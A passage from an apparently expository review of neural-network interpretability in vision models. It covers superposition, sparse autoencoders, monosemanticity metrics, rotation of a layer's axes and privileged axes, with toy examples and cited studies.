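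Gandelsman and colleagues describe mixed units as typical, whereas Goh and colleagues classified only 18% of their sample as mixed. The two teams studied different architectures and layers and applied different standards. Goh and colleagues could count a unit that responds to both Spider-Man and spiders as interpretable because its responses share a theme.

### More features than units

One explanation for mixed units is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues set out in 2022. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as the idea that a network may represent more features than it has dimensions. Under this hypothesis, each feature is a direction in the layer's activation space. There are too many directions for all of them to be perpendicular, so they overlap, and a single unit contributes to many features.

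This is related to the superposition catastrophe but different from it. Suppose two units, X and Y, have to represent four objects. The table also shows the activations of four features that a wider layer could compute from X and Y.

| Object | X | Y | Mug feature | Kettle feature | Jug feature | Shoe feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kettle | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
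| Jug | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shoe | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

X and Y each respond equally to two objects, so neither is localist for any object. The mug feature is (X + Y) / 2 with negative values set to zero, and it responds only to the mug. The features for the other objects use the same formula with different signs on X and Y. If the mug and the kettle appear together and their activations add, X is 0 and Y is 2, and only the mug and kettle features respond, which is correct. But if the mug and the jug appear together, X and Y are both 0 and no feature responds. This failure is called the superposition catastrophe, and it is why the hypothesis assumes that only a few features are active at once.

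### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to find such features without labels. Researchers record a layer's activations for many images and train the autoencoder to reproduce them. The original network does not change. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, describe the basic version in these steps:

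1. The encoder subtracts a constant list b from the layer's activations v and multiplies the result by a matrix of weights.
2. It sets negative values to zero. This gives f, the activations of the features, of which there are usually more than there were units.
3. The decoder multiplies f by a second matrix and adds b back, which gives a reconstruction v̂. Each feature thus adds its own fixed direction to the reconstruction, in proportion to its activation.
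4. Training adjusts both matrices and b to reduce the loss.

loss = ‖v − v̂‖² + λ × (sum of all the activations in f)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, the second penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between them. Some newer versions drop the second term and keep only the K most active features.

In the example with X and Y, the second term can lead the autoencoder to learn one feature per object. Four features for positive X, negative X, positive Y and negative Y would also reproduce every activation perfectly, but representing the mug would then take two features with an activation of 1 each, a total of 2. If all the decoder's directions have length 1, a single mug feature needs an activation of only √2, or about 1.41. The penalty is smaller with one feature per object, so the autoencoder can recover a localist code from units that are not localist.

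The same arithmetic causes a problem for viewpoint. Suppose a layer represents a mug seen from the side as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for the mug and one for the side view. Separate mug and side-view features would need a total activation of 2, while a single feature for "mug from the side", pointing halfway between them, would need only 1.41. An autoencoder with enough features will therefore tend to learn one for each combination. For 1,000 objects seen from nine viewpoints, it would need 9,000 features instead of 1,009. Those features would be extremely selective and have no view tolerance.

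The loss encourages this because the autoencoder has to reproduce everything in the layer, including information about viewpoint, which a linear probe trained to name objects can ignore.

### How specific are the learned features?

Pach and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a large CLIP vision transformer, using ImageNet photographs and allowing about 20 active features per image. They scored each feature by how similar the images that activate it are to one another:

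monosemanticity = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ.

Here aₙ is the feature's activation for image n, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and sₙₘ is the similarity of images n and m, measured by a separate vision network. The sums cover all pairs of different images. The published formula divides by the number of pairs instead, but that version could not produce the paper's high scores.

| Judge of similarity | Original units, average | Learned features, average |
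|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.0135 | 0.12 to 0.23 |
| A smaller CLIP | 0.48 | 0.54 to 0.62 |

These figures are for the last layer, and the ranges cover two kinds of autoencoder with up to 64 times as many features as units. Learned features are 9 to 17 times as specific as the original units in the first row, but at most 30% more specific in the second. The ratio evidently depends heavily on the judging network's general level of similarity.

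The rescaling also puts the original units at a severe disadvantage. They can have negative activations, so an average response often becomes about 0.5 instead of 0. Suppose 1% of the images show parrots, and a unit's activation is 5 for every parrot and ranges from −5 to 4 for other images, with an average of 0. This unit is a grandmother cell for parrots, but after rescaling, parrots have a weight of 1 and other images an average weight of about 0.5, so pairs of parrots account for only 0.04% of the total weight. Its score would be almost the same as that of a unit that responded at random.

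The published scores for the original units are so uniform that they probably reflect the average similarity of two arbitrary photographs rather than what the units respond to. With DINOv2 as the judge, the original units averaged 0.0135 in every layer tested, with hardly any variation between units. With the smaller CLIP as the judge, units from a different model, SigLIP, scored about the same as CLIP's. The comparison therefore does not show how specific the original units are.

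The learned features' own scores are more informative. The best feature in each autoencoder scored between 0.57 and 1.00 in the last layer, and people who compared sets of highly activating images agreed with the score's ranking 79% of the time. But the average was only 0.12 to 0.23, so most features respond to fairly varied images. Allowing only one active feature per image raised the average score to 0.37, but the autoencoder then captured only 31% of the variance in the layer's activations, compared with 75% when it could use 50 features. The variance it misses could include the details that distinguish two similar objects.

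In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) used ImageNet's hierarchy of categories. For each feature, they found the narrowest group, such as whales, that includes every category the feature responds to, and calculated what share of the group's categories it covers. In DINOv2, 479 of 491,520 learned features (about 0.1%) covered more than 99% of their group, compared with none of the 61,440 original units and six of 491,520 random directions. A feature that responds to only one category reaches this level automatically, but in one late layer 90 features covered a whole group of several categories, such as woodwind instruments or warships. These 90 features are good detectors of broad categories rather than of individual objects.

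The learned features keep most of the information needed to classify photographs. A linear classifier reached 83.8% accuracy on ImageNet with them and 83.2% with DINOv2's original activations. But on paintings, cartoons and sculptures, accuracy was 66.3% with the learned features and 75.2% with the original activations. An autoencoder trained on photographs can evidently lose information needed to classify other kinds of images.

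Some features tolerate changes of format. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) reports a CLIP feature that responds to car accidents, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes. The closest feature in DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions, did not respond reliably to all of them. This fits the idea that training with captions leads CLIP to represent the same concept similarly across formats.

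Stevens and colleagues also tested whether the network uses a feature. They changed the feature's activation, decoded the result, and added back whatever the autoencoder had originally failed to reproduce, so that only the chosen feature differed. Changing features for bird markings altered the species that a classifier named. Pach and colleagues raised a single feature in CLIP's vision network, which caused a chatbot that uses this network to write about pencils. These experiments usefully complement silencing a unit, but they don't require assuming that the features are the network's basic parts. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, warn that features can change from one training run to the next, split into several related features, or mix different ones.

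### Rotating a layer's axes

Whether a layer contains a grandmother cell can depend entirely on the axes used to measure it. In the toy layer, neither C nor D identifies the mug, but rotating their axes by 45 degrees gives a unit with activation (C − D)/√2. This unit is a grandmother cell for the mug because it passes the localist test with complete view invariance.

An unrestricted linear probe works equally well either way. Let z be the layer's activations and Q a rotation, so that the new activations are z′ = Qz and QᵀQ = I, where I is the matrix that leaves every list unchanged. For any probe with weights a,

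a · z = aᵀQᵀQz = (Qa) · z′.

A probe with weights Qa therefore gives exactly the same answers from the rotated layer. Gupte and colleagues use this argument to explain how information can remain available in a whole layer while becoming less concentrated in single features. A probe limited to a few units may not give the same answers, because the rotation can spread the information it needs over many more.

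In principle, a sparse autoencoder is also unaffected by rotating the layer's activations, because rotating its encoder and decoder to match gives the same features and the same loss. Its features therefore do not depend on the layer's original axes, although they do depend on the sparsity penalty and the number of features.

Rotating the activations makes a difference if the network then sets negative values to zero. That step turns activations of 1 and −1 into 1 and 0. If a 45-degree rotation first turns them into 0 and −1.41, both become 0 and the information is lost. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* proposes that constraints like this make some axes more useful to a network than others. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that the demands of hard tasks also push networks towards the same axes.

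If a network's axes were arbitrary, we would not expect separately trained networks to share them. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) introduced a way to compare networks that accounts for the tuning of single units. A related test matches each unit in one network to the unit in another whose responses correlate with it best, then checks the match on new inputs. The researcher then rotates one network's activations and repeats the test. Rotation preserves the distances between activation patterns, so a worse match afterwards shows that the original axes had something in common.

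Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found that axes were consistent between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between networks and brains. This is good evidence against the view that unit axes are arbitrary, but the effect can be small. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared one language model with 12 others and found an average correlation of 0.27 between matched units, which fell to 0.25 after a random rotation. The correlation fell for every pair of models, but a rotation chosen to maximise the match gave a better match than the original axes. These figures may not apply to vision networks.

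Shared axes also need not represent individual objects. De Varda and colleagues point out that whether an axis recurs in other systems is a separate question from whether people can name its meaning. Two vision networks might both have a unit for faces but distinguish people along directions that don't align with single units.

### Testing features over controlled views

The sparse autoencoder experiments described above mainly used ordinary photographs with unrecorded viewpoints. They show that a feature can respond consistently to parrots or crashes, but not how its response to one parrot changes as the bird turns.

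Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, come closer to that question by synthesising images to map what a unit tolerates. They start with an image that strongly activates the unit. An evolutionary search then looks for images that differ as much as possible from it in an earlier layer, or in the pixels, while changing the unit's activation as little as possible:

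maximise ‖a(x) − a(x₀)‖ and minimise |u(x) − u(x₀)|.

Here x₀ is the starting image, x is the new image, a is the list of activations in the chosen earlier layer, and u is the unit's activation. Because the search is not limited to a fixed list of transformations, it can find kinds of tolerance that nobody thought to test.

The team applied this mainly to output units for categories, such as cups, in a ResNet-50. Maximising the difference in the pixels mostly changed the images' brightness and contrast. Maximising it in a middle layer changed texture, and maximising it in a late layer changed pose. This suggests that the late layer still distinguishes poses that the output unit responds to similarly, as expected if view tolerance develops gradually.

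The responses matched only approximately. In a version of the network trained to resist small, misleading changes to images, the activation of 77 output units fell by an average of 34% when the researchers maximised the difference in pixels. More importantly, the method does not keep the object the same. A new image that activates the cup unit may show a different cup in a different pose, so the unit's response can reflect tolerance to changes in both viewpoint and identity.

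One could distinguish the two with a grid of rendered cars like the one Madan and colleagues used. Sparse autoencoders of different widths would be trained on a layer's activations, and every feature scored for selectivity for a car model and invariance to viewpoint. If the arithmetic of the penalty holds in practice, narrow autoencoders should have some features that respond to one car in all its views, and wider ones should increasingly replace these with separate features for the car's front and side.
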